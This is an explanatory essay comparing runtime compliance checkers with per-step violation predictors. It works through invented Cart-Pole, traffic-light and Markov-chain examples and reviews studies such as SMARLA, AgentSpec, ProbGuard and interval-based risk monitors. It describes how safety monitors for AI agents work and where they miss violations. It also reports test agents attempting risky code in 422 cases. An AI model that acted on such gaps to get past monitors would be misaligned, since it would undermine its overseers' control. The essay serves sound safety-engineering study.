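# Runtime compliance checking and per-step prediction of safety violations

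## What do the two kinds of monitor do?

A runtime monitor is a program that observes another system while it runs and reports on its behaviour. The system can be ordinary software, a circuit, a robot or an AI agent. Some monitors, called compliance checkers, test what the system has done so far against a requirement written in advance. Others, called violation predictors, estimate at every step how likely the system is to break a requirement later.

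Engineers use monitors because checks made before deployment can miss failures. Martin Leucker points out that even a program proved correct can misbehave because of a compiler bug or because its surroundings differ from what the proof assumed. These checks miss more when a system learns its behaviour. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a violation predictor for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Such an agent may drive a car too fast because speed earns reward, and it can meet far more situations than any round of testing covers.

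Research on compliance checkers is called runtime verification. Its community grew out of a workshop that began in 2001 and became a yearly conference in 2010, according to Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*. Work on violation predictors is more scattered, under names such as predictive monitoring, failure prediction and early warning, and the two fields overlap. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, call predictive monitoring an advanced form of runtime verification, and Leucker allows that a monitor may report the probability that a requirement holds instead of a yes or no. It is therefore safer to classify a monitor by its output, and by whether that output concerns the past or the future, than by the name of its field.

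### Traces, properties and verdicts

A monitor receives a trace, the sequence of states or actions it observes in one run. During the run, the monitor has only a prefix, the part of the trace observed so far. Someone has to choose which observations go into the trace, and that choice limits what the monitor can test. For example, if the trace records only a cart's position, the monitor cannot detect that the cart's motor overheated.

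A property is a requirement stated precisely enough that any complete run either satisfies or violates it. "Never go more than 2.4 units from the centre" is a property, but "stay near the centre" is too vague to be one. A compliance checker outputs a verdict of satisfied, violated or undecided. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, explains that the verdict stays undecided while the rest of the run could still either satisfy or violate the property. Bartocci and colleagues add that a verdict of satisfied or violated is normally final, so the monitor may not change it as the run continues.

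The limit of 2.4 units comes from Cart-Pole, a standard reinforcement learning exercise and one of three tasks Zolfagharian and colleagues used to test SMARLA. A cart moves left and right on a track to keep a pole upright, and a run counts as unsafe if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. In this example, the cart drifts outwards over four steps in one short run. The distances and the predictor's probabilities are invented.

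| Step | Distance from centre | Checker's verdict | Predictor's probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | undecided | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | undecided | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | undecided | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | violated | 1 |

The checker compares each distance with the limit of 2.4. For the first three steps, the cart is inside the limit but could still leave it, so the verdict is "undecided". At step 4 the cart is outside, so the verdict is "violated". If the run had ended with the cart still inside, the verdict would have been "satisfied". The verdict is the same at a distance of 1.0 as at 2.1, but a checker can also report the margin, which is 0.3 units at step 3.

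The predictor uses the same run but also data from earlier ones. Its 0.9 at step 3 means that about nine in ten runs that looked like this one should end with the cart outside the limit. By step 4 the violation has happened, so the 1 is no longer a forecast.

A probability of this kind needs a horizon, the stretch of future time it covers. In *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment*, Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass (2026) predict breakdowns in simulated refrigerators. At each time t, their model uses the sensor readings and the machine's history to estimate the probability of at least one failure after t and no later than t + H. The user sets the horizon, H. They warn that a short H can make the predictions unstable, while a long one makes them harder to act on. For the invented cart, the horizon is the rest of the run. If it were only the next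 step, the probability at step 1 would be at most 0.1, and probably lower, because the cart would have less time to go wrong.

### Alarms and how to count them

To act on a probability, an operator has to decide how high is too high, usually by setting a threshold. An alarm is the monitor's signal that its output has crossed that threshold. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitor the output of language models and count only the first crossing in each run.

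With a threshold of 0.5, the cart's predictor raises its alarm at step 3, one step before the violation. The time between an alarm and the violation it warned of is called the lead time. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 moves the alarm to step 2 and doubles the lead time, but probably also causes more alarms in runs where the cart would have turned back by itself. The checker's "violated" output can serve as an alarm too, but its lead time is zero because it comes at step 4, together with the violation.

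A monitor can be good at detecting a failure without being good at warning of it. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied language models that fall into a loop and repeat themselves. Every looping response in their data ran to the maximum response length, so a rule that flags any response of that length separates looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly. The rule is useless as a warning, however, because it fires only after the model has generated the whole loop.

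Three further measures describe a monitor over many runs. The detection rate is the share of runs with a violation in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe runs in which it raises one. Alarm precision is the share of alarmed runs that would have ended in a violation if nobody had stepped in. Alarm precision is hard to observe in live use, because an operator who stops the cart at step 3 never learns whether it would have crossed the line. Zolfagharian and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by letting every run continue to its end after the alarm.

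Alarm precision can be low even when the false alarm rate is low. Of 1,000 Cart-Pole test runs, 99 broke the limit. SMARLA raised an alarm in all 99 and in 11 of the 901 safe runs, giving a detection rate of 100%, a false alarm rate of about 1% and an alarm precision of 90%. On a simulated highway, where a collision counts as the violation, it raised an alarm in 40 of the 59 runs that ended in a crash and in 46 of the 941 that did not. The false alarm rate was still only about 5%, but alarm precision fell to 47% because safe runs were about sixteen times as common as crashes, so the small share of safe runs that triggered alarms outnumbered the crashes that did.

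Lead time needs the same caution. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a system that predicts faults in the graphics processors of industrial computing clusters, with a median lead time of 17 to 36 hours depending on the fault. A rival method caught every case of one type of fault, but it also raised 121 false alarms, and fewer than 5% of its alarms were correct.

### Where the written requirement comes in

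A predictor depends on the written requirement, even though nobody programs the danger signs into it.

For SMARLA, for example, Zolfagharian and colleagues collected 2,200 runs of the Cart-Pole agent and labelled each one by whether the cart had gone past 2.4 units; 215 had. They then trained the predictor to tell the two groups apart. In operation, SMARLA uses the agent's own estimates of how much reward each action will bring, not the cart's distance. The 2.4-unit limit affects its predictions only through the labels on the training runs. Labelling a run is thus a compliance check made after the run is over.

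Other predictors take the requirement as an explicit input while they run, much as a checker does. In *ProbGuard*, by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), domain experts first define which states are unsafe. The monitor learns from past runs how an agent tends to move from one state to the next, and uses this to compute the probability that the agent will stay out of the unsafe states.

If the track owner lowers the limit to 2.0 units, an engineer changes one number in the checker, but a predictor like SMARLA needs new labels and new training. Cairoli and colleagues note this drawback in earlier methods that learn to map the current state directly to a forecast for one requirement. They prefer to learn how the system moves, generate possible futures and check those against the requirement.

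Flaws in the requirement affect both kinds of monitor. A Cart-Pole run also ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, but Zolfagharian and colleagues do not count that as a safety violation. If a falling pole could hurt someone, a checker for the 2.4-unit limit would miss the fall, and a predictor that learned from the same labels would not be trained to warn of it.

Labels can also be wrong, especially when checking a requirement takes interpretation rather than measurement. De Negri and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge which of the full-length responses were looping and where each loop began. Human reviewers of the test data confirmed 97% to 99% of its "looping" labels, but kept its starting point in only 74% to 92% of the confirmed cases. Errors in the starting point matter for a predictor because its lead time depends on when the loop began.

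### Proof of a breach, or time to prevent one

The checker's output is more valuable to an auditor than the predictor's. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a financial AI system must not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. If the log contains such a transaction with no authorisation before it, the rule was broken, and the checker can identify the entry. The paper is concerned with companies that build products on AI models and may have to answer for what those products do, as Air Canada did in 2024 for false statements by its chatbot. A predicted probability of 0.9 would not settle such a dispute, because a predicted violation may never happen. At step 3, for example, the cart had broken no rule and might still have turned round.

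A final verdict can come too late to prevent damage. Wang and colleagues describe a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. It puts water on to boil and then goes to fetch a parcel from the porch. A checker for this rule can't report a violation until the ten minutes are over, and by then the pot may have boiled dry. A predictor can raise an alarm while the robot is still on its way out, when it could turn back or switch the stove off remotely. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) also gives earlier correction as a reason for estimating violation probabilities in advance. The benefit depends on how long the correction takes, so one step of warning helps the cart only if its motor can stop it within one step.

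Researchers testing a new monitor must also choose a baseline, a simpler or established method to compare it with. A well-chosen baseline can show that added complexity brings little benefit. Schirmer and colleagues compared a single fixed threshold with monitors that fit a separate statistical model to every step. The complex monitors caught somewhat more wrong solutions to mathematics problems but raised their alarms much later.

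On the invented cart run, a violation predictor that beats a compliance checker on lead time has not achieved much, because the checker's lead time is zero by construction. The checker still looks like a natural baseline, since it tests the same requirement and needs no training. In *Predictive Varanus*, Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) declined to compare their predictive monitor directly with the checker it extends because the two do different tasks, though they did measure how much earlier the predictive monitor reached its conclusion. Zolfagharian and colleagues left runtime verification out of their comparison because it verifies compliance with predefined requirements, whereas SMARLA predicts the probability of a violation at each step. The question is whether that difference in aim is a good enough reason to leave it out.

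## How does a compliance checker reach its verdict, and how early can it do so?

A difference in aim matters less if a compliance checker can also react before harm occurs. The checker in the invented cart run could not, because its verdict changed only when the cart crossed the limit. But a checker that also reports a margin can give a warning, and one that evaluates an action before the system carries it out can prevent the harm. Both abilities depend on how the checker turns a written rule into a verdict.

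### From a written rule to a running monitor

Suppose a self-driving car has to follow the rule "once the light is green, move within 3 steps". Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. It adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not". "Always p" means that p holds at every step from now on, "eventually p" that it holds at some step from now on, and "next p" that it holds at the following step. "p until q" means that q becomes true at some step and that p holds at every step before it. The rule then becomes:

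always (if green, then (move, or next move, or next next move, or next next next move))

So whenever the light is green, the car must be moving at that step or at one of the three after it.

A program translates the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and observation. Five states are enough here: one for no countdown, three for a countdown at 3, 2 or 1, and one for a violation. A green light with a stationary car starts the countdown at 3. Each further step without movement lowers it by one, and movement cancels it. If the countdown is at 1 and the car does not move, the automaton enters the violation state and stays there. A light that remains green creates a new deadline at every step, but the automaton only has to track the oldest one, because that deadline comes first and a single movement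 meets them all.

In the following example, two cars face the same light.

| Step | Light | Car A | Countdown for A | Car B | Countdown for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | still | none | still | none |
| 2 | green | still | 3 | still | 3 |
| 3 | green | still | 2 | still | 2 |
| 4 | green | moving | none | still | 1 |
| 5 | green | moving | none | still | violated |

Car A moves at step 4, one step before its deadline. Its verdict is still "undecided", because the light could turn green again and the car could then fail to move. If the run ends after step 5, the checker can output "satisfied". Car B's verdict is "undecided" through step 4 and "violated" at step 5.

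The example also shows that a checker applies its rule literally. If the light turned red at step 3, the countdown would continue, and the car could only comply by running the light. Whoever wrote the rule would have to add an exception.

At each step, the monitor looks up one table entry and stores one new state, so checking is fast and never requires going back over the earlier part of the run. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) reports delays of tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation for Reelay, a monitoring library that updates its state in a similar way.

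The duration of "three steps" depends on how often the monitor records an observation. It is 0.3 seconds at ten observations a second and 3 seconds at one. Bartocci and colleagues warn that extra observations can also cause a rule about what comes next to fail. For example, a rule that red must directly follow green fails if the monitor records a pedestrian pressing the button in between. Timed versions of the logic avoid this by attaching real-time intervals to the operators, as in "eventually, within 3 seconds".

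### The earliest possible verdict

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011) give a prefix the final verdict "violated" if no continuation would satisfy the property, and "satisfied" if every continuation would. The checker therefore reports a violation at the first prefix that has no compliant continuation. For car B, this is the prefix of five steps, because after four steps it could still have complied by moving at step 5. A checker that has only the rule and the observations cannot report the violation any earlier without being wrong in some runs. A checker that also has a model of the car sometimes can, for example if the motor always needs two steps to start.

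To build a monitor with this guarantee, Bauer and colleagues translate both the formula and its negation into automata that accept infinite runs. They then remove every state from which no acceptable continuation starts. The monitor follows both automata at once. If the automaton for the formula has no state left to go to, no continuation can satisfy the property and the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for the negation has none left, no continuation can violate the property and the verdict is "satisfied". While both can continue, the verdict is "undecided". Finally, they merge the two automata into one and reduce it to the smallest equivalent automaton.

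Their worked example comes from C++ programming, where it is risky to start a parallel thread before the program has finished setting up its shared resources. The rule is "no thread starts until initialisation is complete", and its monitor has three states. If a thread starts first, the verdict is "violated". If initialisation finishes first, the verdict is "satisfied" whatever happens afterwards, so monitoring can stop. Until one of these events occurs, the verdict is "undecided". A monitor with only two verdicts would have to call the rule satisfied or violated before either event had occurred.

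In the worst case, the number of states in a monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, which would make long rules impractical to check. Bauer and colleagues found no sign of this growth in a collection of formulas from real projects. For the 54 formulas that a monitor could usefully check, the monitor had about as many states as the formula had symbols.

This guarantee is measured in observations, not seconds. According to Bartocci and colleagues, some monitors make the system wait after every event until the check is complete, so a verdict always arrives before the next event. Others run alongside the system, which slows it down less but may let it continue for a while after a violation. A third group analyses a stored log after the run. All three can use the same automaton, but only the first two can help while the system is running, and only the first can reliably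 stop the next action.

### Rules that never get a verdict

Some rules, such as "the car eventually moves", can't be violated in any finite number of steps. The checker can output "satisfied" as soon as the car moves, but until then the verdict stays "undecided", because the car might still move at the next step. A rule of the form "always p" is violated by one step where p is false, but no finite number of steps where p is true can prove that it will hold forever.

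The rule "Whenever the light is green, the car eventually moves" combines the two problems, so a checker can never reach either verdict on it. The car can make up for any delay by moving later, and after it moves, the light can turn green again. Such rules are common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from the collection, and 43 of those monitors had a single state, whose output is always "undecided".

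The usual remedy is to add a deadline. No run could visibly break the original rule, but once "within 3 steps" is added, car B breaks it at step 5. Another remedy is to define the verdict for when a run ends. Under one convention that Bartocci and colleagues describe, an "eventually" that has not yet come true counts as false at the end of the trace. This suits tasks with a definite end, such as Cart-Pole, but the verdict may not arrive until the last step.

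In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer and colleagues also tried to make "undecided" more informative by splitting it into two verdicts, one for runs that will possibly violate the property and one for runs that will possibly conform to it. Under the green-light rule, the car would get the first verdict while the countdown is running. This warning comes before any violation, but it is weak because the verdict is the same with three steps left as with one.

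### Margins and margin alarms

A checker can give more warning by reporting a numerical margin than by reporting only a pass/fail verdict. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, compare two signals under the rule that if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Both signals satisfy the rule, but a little random noise is enough to make one of them fail. They define the margin as the largest disturbance that a signal can tolerate before its verdict changes.

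To calculate margins, engineers often write the rule in signal temporal logic, which applies the same kind of operators to measured quantities such as distance and speed. Its basic statements are inequalities. The cart's limit, for instance, becomes "always (2.4 − distance ≥ 0)". Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, give a rule for each part of a formula:

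- The margin of an inequality "f ≥ 0" is the value of f.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over the time it covers, and "eventually" takes the largest.

A positive result means that the run satisfies the property, and a negative one that it violates it. On the cart run, the calculation is a subtraction at each step:

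| Step | Distance from centre | Margin | Alarm if below 0.5 | Alarm if below 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | no | no |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | no | yes |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.3 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 2.5 | −0.1 | yes | yes |

Because the rule begins with "always", the run's margin at each point is the smallest value so far. This cart only moves outwards, so the smallest value is also the latest.

With a threshold of 0.5 units, the margin alarm comes at step 3 and gives a lead time of one step. With a threshold of 1.0, it comes at step 2 and gives a lead time of two steps. The invented predictor achieved the same lead times with probability thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3, but it needed data from earlier runs, while the margin alarm needs only the written limit and a subtraction. An alarm at a margin of 0.5 is equivalent to an ordinary compliance checker with a stricter limit of 1.9 units.

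This check is simple, but a margin of 0.3 units is not a probability, and how dangerous it is depends on what the cart does next. A cart at 2.1 units that is rolling back towards the centre sets off the same alarm as one rolling outwards, so a high threshold can produce many false alarms. An engineer can reduce these by including speed in the rule, for example by adding the distance the cart travelled outwards in the last step to its current position. At step 2 this gives 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, which is inside the limit, and at step 3 it gives 2.1 + 0.5 = 2.6, which is outside. The sum is a crude forecast of the cart's next position, but it still doesn't give a probability.

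Donzé and Maler point out that the margin also depends on how high the signal rises, not when. If an event must happen within a certain time, a signal that nearly misses the deadline can therefore have the same margin as one that meets it comfortably. They define a second margin, which measures how far the events in a run could shift in time before the verdict changed. Car A moved one step before its deadline, so it had one step to spare. For the green-light rule, an alarm when the countdown reaches 1 would work much like the cart's margin alarm.

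### Two compliance checkers for cars

Zolfagharian and colleagues cite two studies that apply runtime verification to cars. Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros (2020), in *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA*, monitored an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the car in front. CARLA is a simulator for city driving. Their main requirement was that the gap between the cars should stay larger than a safe distance, which they recalculated at every step:

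safe distance = v·r + ½·a·r² + (v + a·r)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the following car and w the speed of the car ahead. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B, while the following car accelerates at a rate a for its response time r and then brakes only gently, at a rate b. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Zapridou and colleagues set r to 0.05 seconds, the length of one simulation step, and took a = 5.4, b = 2.9 and B = 9.8 metres per second squared from manufacturers' data.

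With these values, two cars travelling at 10 metres per second need a gap of about 13.6 metres, so a gap of 15 metres leaves a margin of 1.4 metres. If the car ahead then slows to 8 metres per second, the safe distance rises to about 15.4 metres and the margin falls to −0.4 metres, so the checker reports a violation while the cars are still 15 metres apart. It calculates this from the physics that the engineers wrote into the requirement, without estimating a probability. The report has zero lead time if the violation is defined as a breach of the safe distance, but positive lead time if it is defined as a collision.

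The researchers used the monitor to choose between two cruise control settings. A plain verdict would have been "violated" for both, but the margins differed. With one setting, the margin fell far below zero when the cars stopped at the second traffic light and stayed negative for more than 300 steps, or 15 simulated seconds. With the other, it dipped slightly below zero and soon recovered, so they kept that setting.

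Zapridou and colleagues then tested two further requirements. The cruise control met the first, a lower limit on acceleration, throughout the run, though sometimes narrowly. It repeatedly broke the second, a limit on how much faster the car ahead may be, after stop signs and when lights turned green. The researchers attributed these violations to ordinary driving and did not count them against the system. The second requirement also shows why margins can be hard to compare. It allows a large speed difference if the car ahead is far away, so its margin is the larger of a speed and a distance, and changing from metres to kilometres could change which is larger.

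All of this work was for design and testing. The simulation paused while the monitor did its calculations, so the experiments did not test whether it could run fast enough in a moving car.

*Towards Runtime Monitoring of Complex System Requirements for Autonomous Driving Functions* (Grundt, Köhne and colleagues, 2022) uses traffic sequence charts, which express a requirement as a row of pictures. Lawyers, psychologists and safety experts can discuss the pictures without learning formal logic, but each picture also has an exact mathematical meaning. In the paper's example, a car approaches an obstacle in its lane. It must change to the left lane, pass the obstacle and return to the right lane within 45 seconds, always keeping a safe distance, defined as the distance the car covers in 2 seconds. The chart divides this requirement into four pictures that must hold one after another.

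One part of the monitor uses the car's position, speed and direction to work out which pictures currently hold. The other part, an automaton with a clock, checks whether the pictures occur in the right order and within the time limit. The verdict remains undecided while the run matches the start of the chart and fewer than 45 seconds have passed. The monitor can report a violation well before the 45 seconds are up. For example, if the car is still in the right lane when it gets too close to the obstacle, no picture fits and no later manoeuvre can make the run compliant.

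Grundt and colleagues tested the monitor's feasibility on a few runs in CARLA. They intended it for validation, the test drives that a system must pass before approval, where an early verdict can save money by ending a failed test. They mention protecting cars in normal operation only as a possible later use. In a follow-up, *Runtime Monitoring of Complex Scenario-based Requirements for Autonomous Driving Functions*, Stemmer, Saxena and colleagues (2025) built such monitors for more realistic requirements and again gave more efficient testing as the benefit.

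Neither of the two cited studies ran its monitor in a car on the road or measured how long before an accident an alarm would come. This is because of what the researchers wanted the monitors for, rather than a limit of the technique. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (2025), for example, proposes a checker for the moment when a light turns amber and the car must either stop or drive on.

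### Blocking an action before it happens

A checker that sees each action before the system carries it out can prevent violations without forecasting them. This is fairly easy to arrange for AI agents built on language models, because the model proposes an action, such as running a program or transferring money, and separate software executes it. A monitor can check the action between those two steps.

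*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is that the agent is about to transfer money, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. Other rules can stop the agent, make it take a substitute action or have the language model reconsider its plan. Rules can also apply after a change in the surroundings or when the agent is about to finish its task.

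In another example, a household robot is told to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. It plans to find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop and pour. The first four actions are harmless, and AgentSpec allows them. Before the fifth, AgentSpec checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The laptop isn't on the list, so AgentSpec stops the robot. The checker only has to test whether the run would break the rule with the next action added. That action is already known, so the checker doesn't need to predict what the robot might do later. One action of warning is enough because the software can block the action before the robot takes it.

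Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. The first writes and runs code, and they gave it 750 risky instructions from a public test set, 30 for each of 25 types of risk. The agent refused many of them but tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these. Of the 89 unflagged programs, 58 belonged to two types of risk where the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those 58 programs, the rules flagged 91% of the attempts. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary. Because every instruction was meant to be risky, the test does not measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

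The test with household robots included both dangerous and safe tasks. AgentSpec reduced the share of dangerous tasks the robot completed from as much as 79%, depending on the type of hazard, to zero. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a small drop for that much protection.

For self-driving cars, AgentSpec's rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios tested, which included running a red light and driving too fast in fog. Wang and colleagues took these rules from an earlier system for repairing violations in the same set of scenarios, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules would work in unfamiliar situations. One rule makes the driving software keep a larger distance if the car in front is less than 10 metres away. The rule has to act before a collision because a collision isn't an action that a monitor can block.

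Checking a rule took between 1 and 3 milliseconds on average, while the coding agent needed about 25 seconds for a task and the robot about 10. Writing the rules takes more effort. The researchers wrote the coding agent's rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test set, although they tried to limit overfitting by developing the rules on a tenth of the cases. They also had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, 96% of the actions they blocked were dangerous, but they caught only 71% of the dangerous actions. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring and stopped the robot from watering plants. Newer models may well write better rules, but a checker will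 still miss violations that its rules don't cover, whether a person or a model wrote them.

Blocking works best when the harm lies in a single action that a rule can describe. It is harder to apply when a robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, because leaving is allowed, and so is staying out for up to ten minutes. An engineer could forbid the robot to leave at all while the stove is on, which would prevent violations but also rule out two-minute trips. To block only the long trips before they start, the monitor would need an estimate of how long the robot will be away.

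## How does a predictor produce a violation probability at every step?

Nobody knows exactly how long the robot will spend on the porch, so the monitor has to estimate a probability. If it outputs a 2% chance that the robot will break the ten-minute rule, the owner needs to know what period the 2% covers to decide whether to worry.

### Three meanings of one number

A monitor that outputs a violation probability at every step may be estimating any of three quantities:

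- the chance of a violation at exactly the next step
- the chance of a violation within the next h steps
- the chance of a violation at any time before the run ends

One formula links them:

P(violation within h steps) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₕ)

Here p₁ is the chance of a violation at the next step, p₂ is the chance of one at the step after that if the first step had none, and so on. Each bracket is the chance of completing one more step without a violation, so their product is the chance of completing all h steps without one. With h = 1 the formula gives the first quantity, and with h equal to the number of steps left it gives the third.

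If the chance of a violation is 2% at each of 50 steps, the system completes the run without one with a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. The chance of a violation during the run is therefore about 64%, and the chance within the first ten steps is about 18%. At the start of the run, three monitors with the same information could output 0.02, 0.18 and 0.64 because the first predicts over the next step, the second over the next ten steps and the third over the whole run. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, only the third would raise an alarm.

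The steps don't have to be independent, because each p already takes the earlier steps into account. But all the p's must be forecasts made at the same moment. At three successive steps, the invented cart predictor output 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, each the probability of a violation during the rest of the run. These are estimates of the same event, so entering them into the formula would count one possible violation three times.

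The total probability of a violation does not determine the probability at each step. A 64% chance over 50 steps may come from a 2% chance at every step, or from a 64% chance at one step, such as a busy junction, and no chance at the other 49.

Researchers often predict the probability that a run will violate the property within h further steps, given its path so far. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines risk this way and tests horizons of 5 to 35 steps.

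The most direct way to estimate any of the three is to train a classifier that maps current observations to a probability, as Zolfagharian and colleagues did for SMARLA. Other methods first model how the system moves, which makes it easier to see how the probability was calculated and what could make it wrong.

### Counting moves between states

One such model is a Markov chain. An engineer divides the system's possible situations into a limited number of states and counts how often the system moved from each state to each other state in earlier runs. One state stands for a violation and is absorbing, which means the chain never leaves it.

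Suppose the cart has three states: "centre" for distances up to 1.5 units, "edge" for distances from 1.5 to 2.4, and "violated". The counts in this table are invented.

| From | To centre | To edge | To violated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 900 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Edge | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities. From the edge, for example, the cart returns to the centre with probability 0.5, stays at the edge with probability 0.3 and crosses the limit with probability 0.2.

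Let c(h) be the chance of a violation within h steps for a cart in the centre, and e(h) the same for a cart at the edge. Each can be worked out from the values for one step fewer:

c(h) = 0.9 × c(h−1) + 0.1 × e(h−1)

e(h) = 0.5 × c(h−1) + 0.3 × e(h−1) + 0.2

With no steps left, both chances are zero. With one step left, c is still 0 and e is 0.2. With two steps left, c is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and e is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.26. Repeating the calculation gives longer horizons:

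| Horizon in steps | Chance from the centre | Chance from the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The earlier formula gives the same result. For a cart that starts at the edge, p₁ is 0.2. Of the carts that survive the first step, three in eight are still at the edge, so p₂ is 3/8 × 0.2 = 0.075, and the formula gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.925 = 0.26.

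The monitor can store this table before the run starts and then look up one entry at each step. The table also shows a drawback of a long horizon. Over three steps, a cart at the edge is more than six times as likely to cross the limit as one in the centre. Over 50 steps, the two probabilities are nearly equal because most carts cross the limit wherever they start, so an alarm based on them would barely distinguish danger from normal operation.

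A chain needs a list of states and enough recorded runs to count the moves between them. It also relies on the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. The invented chain breaks this assumption because, like the simple margin alarm, it ignores whether the cart is rolling outwards or back. An engineer can split "edge" into two states, one for each direction, but then each state has fewer observations.

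Rarely visited states are a problem for a safety monitor. Suppose a state leads to a violation one time in five, but the recorded runs visited it only five times. There is about a one in three chance that none of those visits ended in a violation, and the chain would then give a violation from that state a probability of zero.

Skurka and colleagues measured this kind of error on simulated benchmarks where they could calculate the true risk. Their models also allow for noisy sensors. On a benchmark with two robots that might collide, a monitor built from plain counts underestimated the risk for almost half of the test sequences, though most of these errors were small. But on a benchmark designed to have regions that the system rarely enters, the monitor rated some high-risk sequences as low-risk.

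Their remedy is to store an interval for each transition probability instead of a single value. Every interval starts out almost as wide as possible, and new data move each of its ends by the rule

new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N)

where N is the number of new visits to the state, k is how many of them led to the transition in question, and n is the weight given to earlier evidence. With a starting interval of 0.01 to 0.99 and n = 5, five visits without a violation give an interval of about 0.005 to 0.5. With 100 violations in 500 visits, it shrinks to about 0.20 to 0.21. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any chain within the intervals allows, so a rarely visited state looks dangerous until there is evidence that it is safe.

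On the two-robot benchmark, this monitor almost never underestimated the risk, and on most benchmarks it raised only slightly more false alarms than an ideal monitor. Avoiding underestimates depends on the true probabilities lying inside the intervals and on the engineer having chosen the right states. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the system's variables in a benchmark based on snakes and ladders, the interval monitor underestimated some risks too.

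They also found that their monitors were more accurate than two that learn directly from observations without a list of states. Markov chains would probably have a smaller advantage on a real system, because the benchmarks were themselves Markov models and the chain learner knew which transitions were possible. ProbGuard, which applies a Markov chain to AI agents, is given only the states that experts define.

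### When sensors hide the state

A lookup table is of little use if the monitor can't tell which state the system is in. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an autonomous plane that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The plane's cameras sometimes misreport the vehicle's position.

The usual solution is filtering. The monitor keeps a belief, which is a list of the possible states with a probability for each, and updates it after every sensor reading:

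1. It uses a model of the system to work out where each possible state could lead.
2. It multiplies the probability of each new state by the chance of getting the actual sensor reading there.
3. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each state's probability by the risk in that state and adds up the products.

In a simplified version of the paper's example, the vehicle starts on the right, and the model gives it an even chance of staying there or moving to the middle. The next sensor reading is "middle", which has a probability of 3/4 if the vehicle is in the middle and 1/3 if it is still on the right. Multiplying the probabilities gives 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 for the middle and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for the right. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives a probability of 9/13 (69%) for the middle and 4/13 (31%) for the right.

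The paper does not specify the risk in each state. If the chance of a crash within the horizon were 30% when the vehicle is in the middle and 2% when it is on the right, the monitor would output 0.69 × 0.30 + 0.31 × 0.02, or about 21%. If the next reading is "left", the estimated probability that the vehicle has reached the left rises to 99.9%, which lowers the risk.

This works well as long as every movement has a known probability. But the vehicle's driver may receive an order to wait, and nobody has data on how often that happens. A model that combines known probabilities with open choices is called a Markov decision process. Junges and colleagues report the highest risk that any sequence of choices could produce. If the model is right, an output of 21% means the risk is at most 21%, and the observed frequency of crashes may be much lower.

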